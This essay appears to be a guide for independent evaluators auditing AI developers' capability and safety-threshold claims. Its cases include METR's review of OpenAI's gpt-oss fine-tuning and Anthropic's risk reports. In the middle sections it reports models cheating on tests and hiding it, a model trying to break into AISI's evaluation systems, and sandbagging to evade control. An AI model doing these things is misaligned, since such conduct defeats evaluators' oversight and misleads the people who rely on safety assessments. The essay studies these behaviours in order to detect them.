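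Evaluators should probably accept OpenAI's request but treat the Codex run as a repeat of the developer's own process. They still need at least one harness that works differently. They should also ask OpenAI for a record of the elicitation methods it tried and abandoned, since a method that failed with an older model may work with a newer one.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

The most detailed public example of outsiders checking a developer's elicitation is from 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss. Once the weights were public, the company wouldn't be able to recall the model or stop people from retraining it, so it wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology or hacking.

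OpenAI tried to fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker would, which it called *malicious fine-tuning*. It assumed the attacker had technical skill, relevant data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Using its own reinforcement learning system, OpenAI trained one version of the model for biology and another for hacking. It compared both with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below High. In OpenAI's own tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others, while the hacking version scored below o3 on every hacking test. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss couldn't reach High even after this training.

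METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and the scope of the review was deliberately narrow. Its recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR wasn't asked whether OpenAI should release the weights. It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the reviewers had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

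METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that scores on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, are robust | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors |
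| Plot scores against computing budget in biology and hacking | Published plots, although METR mentions them for only one evaluation |
| Say what computing, skill and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from inability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria |

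METR considered the first five implemented and the last partly addressed. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's breakdown adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional tests. OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, who also included the nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

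OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to use best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, in all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the rest. Wallace and colleagues' results partly support this, since none of their extra methods on hacking tasks added more than four percentage points. But an evaluator would want to test that assumption, at least on the biology tasks closest to the threshold.

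The missing criteria were a more serious problem. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model's rating might therefore depend heavily on this one test. OpenAI described its decision as a holistic process and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share the thresholds or its reasons for them. METR could judge whether OpenAI was trying hard to raise the score, but not how high the score would have to be. And if OpenAI had been wrong to put o3 below High, comparing gpt-oss with o3 would have repeated the mistake.

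The reviewers' advice improved the experiments, but by METR's and OpenAI's accounts, nobody outside the company repeated the fine-tuning. METR reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss, then read the published results. SecureBio did test the trained biology model. Wallace and colleagues report that the model performed about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's automated tests, although the model card describes it as below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Neither document mentions an outside test of the version trained for hacking.

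Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited the model's full ability. Their training data were fairly small and had gaps, their harnesses were simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. All three would make the estimate too low. After the release, anyone with enough money could download the weights and try to elicit more, and outsiders can't do this with closed models. But this check came too late to affect OpenAI's decision, and an outsider wouldn't have had OpenAI's training system.

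### The elicitation team as management's expert

METR had to rely on OpenAI's researchers because they were probably better than anyone else at drawing abilities out of OpenAI's models. Financial auditors have a rule for similar situations, such as when a mining company's accounts depend on an ore estimate by its own geologist. FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2016), the British standard on audit evidence, calls this geologist a *management's expert*. The auditor has to assess the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it is suitable evidence for the claim.

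A developer's elicitation team will usually do well on competence. "Capabilities" refers to whether the experts were able to use their skill, including whether they had enough time and resources. The evaluator can ask how many weeks the team spent on this model and how that compares with other projects. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less tuning for the others. If a developer spent a month raising its score on a coding benchmark that it advertises and two days on the bioweapons test, the bioweapons score probably falls further short of what the model can do.

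The weak point of a developer's own elicitation is the team's objectivity. The British standard lists several threats to objectivity, including self-interest, intimidation and reviewing one's own work. It also says that an auditor can't ordinarily regard an expert on the company's staff as more objective than its other employees. An elicitation team may own shares in the developer, report to the executive in charge of the launch, and decide for itself when it has tried hard enough. The evaluator should find out who can tell the team to stop and whether anyone has done so.

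US PCAOB rules require more persuasive evidence when the company has more influence over the specialist's judgment. The auditor has to check the specialist's qualifications and also examine the data, assumptions and methods behind the work, as with any other estimate. For an elicitation team, that means going through the settings above, however skilled its members are.

An outside firm hired by the developer can also be a management's expert. The British standard suggests that such a firm may be less exposed to intimidation than an employee, so SecureBio's biology results deserve somewhat more weight than the same results from OpenAI's staff would. The evaluator should still read the contract to see who set the scope and controlled the report.

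The comparison with a geologist is slightly too favorable to elicitation teams. Geologists often belong to a professional body with technical standards, and an auditor can ask whether they followed them. Elicitation has few settled standards, so the evaluator needs a more direct test of the team's skill. The evaluator could collect tasks that ordinary users have already completed with the same model, or with its predecessor if the new model isn't out yet, and run them in the team's setup. If the model fails many of them there, the team is under-eliciting it.

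## Making an independent capability estimate

An evaluator who reruns the developer's test with better settings is still using the developer's tasks. If those tasks have little to do with the threshold, better settings won't reveal the problem. The evaluator can avoid this by making an independent estimate. To do so, they test the model on their own tasks and arrive at a figure before comparing it with the developer's.

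An independent estimate can determine whether the evaluator accepts the developer's claim. METR (2026), for instance, wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

### The procedure

An independent estimate takes six steps:

1. Choose tasks that the developer hasn't seen.
2. Build a harness or adapt an existing one.
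3. Write down the result you expect before looking at the developer's number.
4. Run the tasks, at several budgets if possible.
5. Correct for invalid results.
6. State a range.

*Tasks.* OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks, because a model may have seen public ones in training or may find the answers online. It also suggests checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. Developers can also deliberately train for public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks in the one-minute to 16-hour range come from HCAST, a suite whose task descriptions are all published. A developer could use these descriptions to write practice material or pay a data vendor to do so.

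Testing on famous benchmarks or on tasks the developer chose can wrongly suggest that a model is below a threshold, even though leaked tasks push the score up. The model may recognise a famous benchmark as a test and behave differently, and the developer may have chosen tasks it knew the model was bad at.

Private tasks take a lot of work to write and maintain. When METR revised its 170-task suite in January 2026, it changed 53 tasks and removed 15, together 40% of the suite, and added 73 new ones. An evaluator with two weeks can't build a suite from scratch, and should instead keep a stock of tasks and draw a random sample for each engagement. The evaluator will need to keep adding to the stock, because a developer who hosts the model can usually record every task run on it.

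The tasks also have to be hard enough that the model doesn't solve nearly all of them. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only that the model's ability is above the range the test can measure. This is a growing problem for tests of AI research ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

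The evaluator can start from the developer's harness but should also try one that works differently, and should tune both on practice tasks only.

People tend to anchor on a number they have already seen, so before looking at the developer's scores, the evaluator should record an expected range and the reasons for it. For example, they might expect 30% to 45% because the previous model scored 25% and recent models have gained about 10 points each. They should also decide in advance how to score runs in which the model cheats, since it is hard to choose a rule fairly after learning which one would clear the model. If the team needs the developer's scores early to check that the model is running properly, one member can make that check without telling the others the numbers.

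Cheating can invalidate a model's results, and the evaluator can't rely on the model to admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating. To estimate how much the monitor missed, AISI compared its verdicts with examples that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

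Failures can be invalid as well. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Its failure on the task was no evidence that it lacked the ability, and the attempted break-in was more informative. The evaluator should check failures for errors as carefully as successes.

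The evaluator's range should reflect both chance and the choices made in the analysis. Auditors may include only amounts they can support with evidence. An evaluator can usually support the lower end, since the model achieved that score, but may have no evidence for any particular upper end. If so, the report should give the lower end and say that the tests don't establish an upper one.

### Why failures are weaker evidence than successes

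One valid success refutes a claim that a model can't do a task, however poor the harness was. A success is valid if the model did the work itself, without finding an existing answer or getting hints from staff, and the grader was right to accept it.

A failure supports the claim only to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Suppose that an evaluator starts out thinking there is a probability *p* that the model can write a certain kind of exploit, and that the test would reveal this ability with probability *s*. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability is now:

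p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p*, the initial probability that the model has the ability, is 30%, and a test doesn't reveal the ability. If the test would reveal it 90% of the time when the model has it, the probability falls to about 4%. If the test would reveal it 40% of the time, the probability falls to about 20%. If the test would reveal it only 10% of the time, the probability is still about 28%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

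Outside evaluators often have less time and skill with the model than the developer does, so their score may be lower only because their test was worse. The developer could then truthfully announce that independent experts had found even less ability than its own staff did, which would probably reassure the public.

An evaluator who is bad at elicitation will mostly make errors that favour the developer. The errors of a financial auditor who is bad at valuing businesses are less one-sided, because the auditor might value a division too high or too low.

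Even a rough estimate of *s* is therefore worth making. The evaluator can run its own harness and the developer's on the same tasks, and if the developer's does better, the evaluator's low score deserves little weight. The evaluator can also have two teams work separately. If one team gets the model to do something the other thought it couldn't, the other team's failures on similar tasks are weak evidence too.

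### A worked example

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a certain type of hacking task. The developer tests its new model on 100 such tasks, reports a 35% success rate, and claims the model is below the threshold.

An evaluator writes 100 private tasks of the same type, and the model completes 28 of them in the evaluator's own harness. The model has now scored well below 50% on two separate tests, and an evaluator who is short of time might stop there.

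This evaluator instead reruns the private tasks in the developer's harness. The model completes 33 tasks at the developer's usual budget, 40 at three times that budget, and 47 at ten times.

| Tasks | Harness | Budget | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | Developer's | Usual | 35% | 26% to 44% |
| Evaluator's | Evaluator's | Usual | 28% | 19% to 37% |
| Evaluator's | Developer's | Usual | 33% | 24% to 42% |
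| Evaluator's | Developer's | 3 times usual | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| Evaluator's | Developer's | 10 times usual | 47% | 37% to 57% |

The intervals allow for luck in which 100 tasks the tester happened to write. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the highest score, this gives:

0.47 ± 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100) = 0.47 ± 0.098

The model's true success rate in this setup could therefore easily be anywhere from about 37% to 57%. That range includes the 50% threshold, so the test hasn't established whether the model is above or below it.

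More tasks would help with this part of the problem, but if the model kept scoring 47%, the evaluator would need more than 1,000 to bring the top of the interval down to 50%.

The rising score is a separate problem that more tasks wouldn't solve. The model gained 7 points each time the budget roughly tripled. If this continued, the model would score about 54% at thirty times the usual budget. The score might level off at 48%, but the evaluator can't tell without running the test, and the developer can't assume it will level off.

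The 28% and 35% scores looked much safer, because even the tops of their intervals are below 50%. But those intervals don't account for a weak harness or a small budget, which affected the scores here more than chance did.

The evaluator should rely on the best valid score rather than average the scores. The model's poor results in worse setups don't change what it achieved in the best one, and averaging 28%, 35% and 47% gives about 37%, which would make the model seem comfortably below the threshold.

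This rule has a drawback when the evaluator tries many setups, because the best score will be partly luck. Suppose ten setups are equally good, with a true success rate of 40%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 fresh tasks. The highest of the ten scores would average about 47% or 48%. The evaluator should rerun the winning setup on new tasks before relying on its score.

Correcting for shortcuts and broken tasks also changes the score. Suppose that 4 of the 47 successes used a shortcut, and 5 of the 53 failures were on tasks that nobody could have solved. After dropping those 5 tasks, the evaluator should publish three scores: 43 out of 95 (45%) if the shortcuts count as failures, 43 out of 91 (47%) if they are left out, and 47 out of 95 (49%) if they count as successes.

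The report might put it like this:

> In the strongest setup we tried, the model completed 47% of the tasks (95% interval: 37% to 57%). Its score was still rising at the largest budget we could afford. We cannot conclude from these results that the model is below the 50% threshold.

### Models that hold back

A bigger elicitation budget doesn't help if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately failing some tasks it can do. Its score will level off as the budget grows, just as it would if it couldn't do those tasks. A flat curve is normally a good sign that the elicitation was thorough, but it can also be the result of sandbagging.

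CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. AISI's finding dates from December 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its deployment or lead OpenAI to make it unlearn the ability. GPT-5.5 still got 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of samples in this condition, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

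This suggests that the threat itself revealed the test. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it always would, or because it realised this was a test of its honesty. The results don't show which explanation is correct, but they do rule out a model that sandbags crudely whenever it has a reason to.

A model can suspect a test and still try its best, so the 52% isn't a rate of sandbagging. But the more often a model suspects a test, the less evidence evaluators have of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Suspicion may also become harder to detect. Apollo found it by reading GPT-5.5's reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

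An evaluator can look for sandbagging by running the same tasks with and without a mention of the consequences of a high score. If the model does much worse when a high score would count against it, that is evidence of sandbagging. Another sign is that the model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. Neither check would catch a model that sandbags consistently and imitates a weaker model well.

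Further training is a more direct check. AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game" published in December 2025, and researchers have run other experiments on models they had trained to hide an ability. A small amount of training on correct solutions generally recovers most of the hidden ability, often when better prompts don't. Training is less dependable when no correct solutions are available. Training that only rewards success can also fail, because there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a real attempt.

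A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, since the training may have taught it something new. But if the attackers described in the claim could do the same training, the evaluator should use the higher score in either case.

Most outside evaluators don't have enough access to train a developer's model. They can ask the developer's staff to do it, and then test the trained model on private tasks that the staff haven't seen.

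### METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic

An evaluator can also make an independent estimate from the developer's data, without running new tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious example so far. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

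The answer matters for one of Anthropic's thresholds. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

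METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed staff and received data on training methods, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Its main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale.

The calculation divides the index's slope after October 2025 by its slope before. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, which means that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast as before.

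| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Growth in the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The 95% interval is narrower than the range in the row below it because it covers only the statistical error within one analysis. Judged by the interval alone, 1.4 would look implausibly low, but METR got that figure by including other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

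METR's analysis was independent, but most of the observations came from Anthropic. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could also decline METR's requests, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including more of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

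Comparing slopes protects against some errors in the developer's data. If Anthropic's tests had always understated its models' scores by 5 points, both slopes would be unaffected. But if its staff had become better at elicitation during the past year, the newer models would have gained points that the older ones never got. If 3 of the 19 points in the example came from better elicitation, the acceleration would be only 1.6.

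METR doesn't seem to have found a large speedup just because it expected one. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A prediction like this helps readers see that the evidence changed somebody's mind.

The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. It also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

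One such factor might be training models to reason at length before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so about a year later. Neither company has had a second doubling. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-off boost later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had found that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models, which is consistent with this.

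This objection is serious for the second part of Anthropic's threshold, because a late boost from reasoning wouldn't count as AI automating research. The objection fits the public data at least as well as METR's explanation does. METR saw much more than the public data, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from telling whether that evidence resolves the objection.

Cotra roughly checks what METR's estimate would imply. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone would mean improving them about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers' labour would have to become about 4 to 9 times as productive, which is the square of the speed-up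 in algorithms. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal Slack polls. The two figures are close, but this only weakly supports METR's estimate. METR gave the polls limited weight because the respondents hadn't thought about their answers for long, and Cotra's figure would change a lot under slightly different assumptions.

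Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" seems about right on the public evidence, since defensible estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the threshold is 2.

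## Looking for bias in the developer's estimates

When an estimate is as close to a threshold as Anthropic's was to 2, small choices can determine which side it falls on. A developer makes dozens of these choices in a single evaluation. An evaluator who finds each one reasonable still has to check whether they all shift the estimate in the same direction.

### Reasonable choices that add up

ISA 540 requires auditors to consider whether management's judgments show signs of bias, even if each judgment is reasonable by itself. American auditors compare the estimates in the accounts with the figures that the evidence best supports. If each difference is small but together they increase profit, the auditor has to consider whether management is biased.

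Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 44% of a set of tasks, and the threshold is 50%. The developer used the smaller of two common token budgets, kept last year's harness, marked ambiguous answers as wrong and counted cheating as failure. There is a good argument for each choice. But if a more neutral choice would have added 2 points each time, the four together would have raised the score to 52%.

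An evaluator can detect bias by listing the developer's choices and noting which way and roughly how far each one moves the result. If four choices were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the developer about one time in 16. In practice, the same team usually makes all of them, so a single habit, such as strict grading, may explain several.

The direction of bias to watch for depends on the audience. A developer would like regulators to believe that its model is below the threshold and customers to believe that it is extremely capable.

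### The signs and their AI counterparts

ISA 540 lists signs of possible bias, including a change of method based on management's subjective view that circumstances have changed, assumptions that produce the figure management wants, and a pattern of optimism or pessimism. These and some related signs have close counterparts in AI evaluation.

| Sign | In a company's accounts | In a safety claim |
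|---|---|---|
| Changed method or threshold | Managers switch valuation methods in the year the old one would have shown a loss. | The developer rewrites a threshold that its next model might cross, or stops relying on a test that the model has passed. |
| Estimates just on the favourable side of a line | Goodwill comes out 1% or 2% above its carrying amount every year. | Model after model scores slightly below the threshold. |
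| Selective follow-up | Managers recheck only the loans that look likely to default. | Staff investigate only the results that suggest a dangerous ability. |
| Favourable assumptions | The growth rate comes from the top of the plausible range. | The budget is small, or the developer attributes a jump in ability to a cause that doesn't count. |
| Different figures for different audiences | The forecast behind the goodwill test is rosier than the one in the internal budget. | The developer tells investors that AI is transforming its research and tells safety reviewers that the effect is modest. |

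A single result just below a threshold is weak evidence of bias, because some unbiased results will land there. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes one example, a trial with Claude Opus 4 in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model without its safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, while those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was 2.53, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for requiring stronger safeguards.

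The ratio could have been anywhere from about 2 to 3, given the 13-point margin. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have pointed out that 2.53 is less than 2.8. Anthropic applied them anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that Opus 4 needed them. An evaluator who records the choices that favour the developer should also record choices like this one.

### The survey of 16 employees

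Anthropic's February claim about automated research is a good example because METR examined it in detail. A survey of 16 staff became the main evidence partly because Anthropic's tests had stopped supporting the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if a model scored below 0.6.

So the developer began relying more on a different kind of evidence just as a test produced an unwelcome result. An auditor would ask whether the developer would have given the survey as much weight if the model had scored 0.59. There are innocent explanations. The person who designed the tests had set the 0.6 threshold by judgment, Anthropic had run similar surveys before, and it published the score that crossed the threshold.

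This survey also deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had focused on "superusers". Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which Anthropic described as more modest than in the earlier surveys. The change in sample may explain some of that difference. A broader sample better shows how much the model helps a typical employee, but heavy users probably know more about the most it can do. Some of the respondents' experience was also with checkpoints earlier than the final one.

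The questionnaire's design favoured low answers. Its title included ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic would have to adopt if the model crossed the threshold, and its opening line described the survey as a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might anchor people towards understating the model's capabilities, but rated it a minor issue. METR considered the answer options a significant issue because the lowest was "under 50%".

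METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI in the same way, however, their answers would have made the model look more capable than it was, which would have worked against the company's claim.

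#### Why selective follow-up causes bias without any pressure

Anthropic contacted five employees because their survey answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if the conversations are neutral.

Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe the model meets the threshold and 12 don't. A quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the 4 answers no and 3 of the 12 answer yes, so the survey shows 6 yeses and 10 noes. The developer asks the 6 who said yes what they meant. Three realise their mistake and switch to no, which leaves 3 yeses. The correct number is 4, but the developer didn't question the employees who said no, so it missed the one who had answered no by mistake.

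The developer could avoid this bias by following up with everyone, or with an equal share of those who gave the reassuring answer. It would also help if the interviewer had no stake in the result and kept a transcript.

#### The missing answer

One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold, but the Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the person believed the model was below the threshold. METR proposed saying instead, accurately, that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

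METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest". This made the result sound slightly stronger, because an employee might think that modest improvements wouldn't be enough but large ones would.

METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as published and one that assumed the corrections. It recommends that readers use the first. That seems right, since readers of a review that described only the corrected text would not learn that the published report had favoured the developer.

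#### What the answers could support

The survey supports only the conclusion that most of the staff Anthropic asked did not think Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Because of its answer options, it couldn't show that the chance was very low.

It also doesn't establish what the rest of the staff thought. Even if all 16 had answered no and had been a random sample of the company, up to 17% of employees could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

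The reasons people gave may be the most useful part of the survey. They said the model couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. An evaluator can test the first claim by giving the model a week-long project. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option such as "under 1%" or a blank where respondents can enter any percentage. It also suggested measures that don't depend on opinion, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

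Most of the faults METR listed made the risk seem lower, but METR was reviewing a claim that risk was very low, so it had more reason to look for faults of that kind. An evaluator who wants to measure bias should look equally hard for choices that made the model seem more dangerous.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 the question had changed from whether AI could replace a researcher to how much it was accelerating research. In the public version of its second Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

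Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it was much more definite than the evidence justified. If the best estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 44%. If Anthropic had good reason to think the estimate was too high and lowered it to 1.9, the chance would still be about 31%. The standard error here is invented, but a realistic one would probably be larger, since METR's later estimates under different assumptions varied far more than this.

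The public report did include some hedging. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, explains that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. But readers didn't know that Anthropic's estimate was almost at the line.

METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which is close to what Anthropic had written privately. Both judgments differ more from the sentence published in August than from each other.

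METR quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions in the acceleration assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information" that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa notes that METR didn't endorse this explanation. The concern is reasonable for details of training methods, but it is harder to see how the words "roughly two" would have helped a competitor in August. In November, Anthropic let METR publish a similar figure.

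The wording mattered because Anthropic plans to complete certain measures by the time its models reach the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes these measures in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include ambitious research on security, complete logs of all critical AI development, and internal testers who find more ways around the safeguards than the company's bug bounty programs do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them.

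An evaluator can also compare what a company tells different audiences. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so they may be more cautious in a filing and more reassuring in a safety report. The filing also came more than two months after the Risk Report, so progress in between could explain some of the difference.

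#### Other assumptions in the August report

The August report introduced CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

Anthropic had removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably. This keeps the test hard enough to be useful, but it lowers every model's score. Suppose there were originally 100 problems and Anthropic removed 40. A model that solves 62.8% of the remaining 60 and all 40 of the removed problems has solved about 78 of the original 100, which is much closer to 85%. Anthropic may have chosen the 85% with the harder set in mind, so an evaluator should ask how it arrived at that number.

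Anthropic also believed that AI had not caused the jump in ability that came with its Mythos models. This belief favours the company, because only acceleration plausibly due to AI counts toward the threshold. It may still be right, and METR later reached a fairly similar view about late 2025.

### When the threshold changes

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two updated thresholds near the beginning, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. This makes the changes easier for readers to judge, but it doesn't show that they were justified.

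In February, Anthropic described the dangerous level of automated research as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The revised threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. This is stricter in some ways, because it gives a number for "dramatically" and addresses METR's objection that research could speed up dangerously before AI automates all of it.

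The new version also leaves room for judgment about the baseline, which is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on average and by 12 during their best sustained period, and now improve by 20. The acceleration is 2x measured against the average but only 1.67x against the best period. A developer that decides how long "sustained" is can therefore influence whether it has crossed the threshold.

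Anthropic describes crossing the threshold as a possible early warning, not as evidence that the danger has arrived. Its main worry is a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research so much that a single year brings the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times more computing power. A doubling is small by comparison, which is a good reason to choose a low threshold but not to ignore it once a model crosses it, since an early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it.

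The change to the weapons threshold looks more like a loosening. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to conclude that they did not meet the old one.

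The new wording may have a good reason, perhaps that experts decided an attack would become possible if a model could substitute for a scarce virologist. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it is harmless, and that the bar for relaxing a rule should be much higher when a model is about to break it. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. But even when a developer makes good decisions, its thresholds can become less useful to outsiders, who can no longer predict what it will do.

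An evaluator who finds a changed threshold should apply the old and new thresholds to the same model and publish both results. Similarly, a company that changes an accounting policy usually has to restate last year's figures under the new one. The evaluator should also ask when the developer began drafting the change and what it knew by then about the next model's scores. If the draft is older than the scores, the change is much less suspicious.

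### Comparing old estimates with what happened

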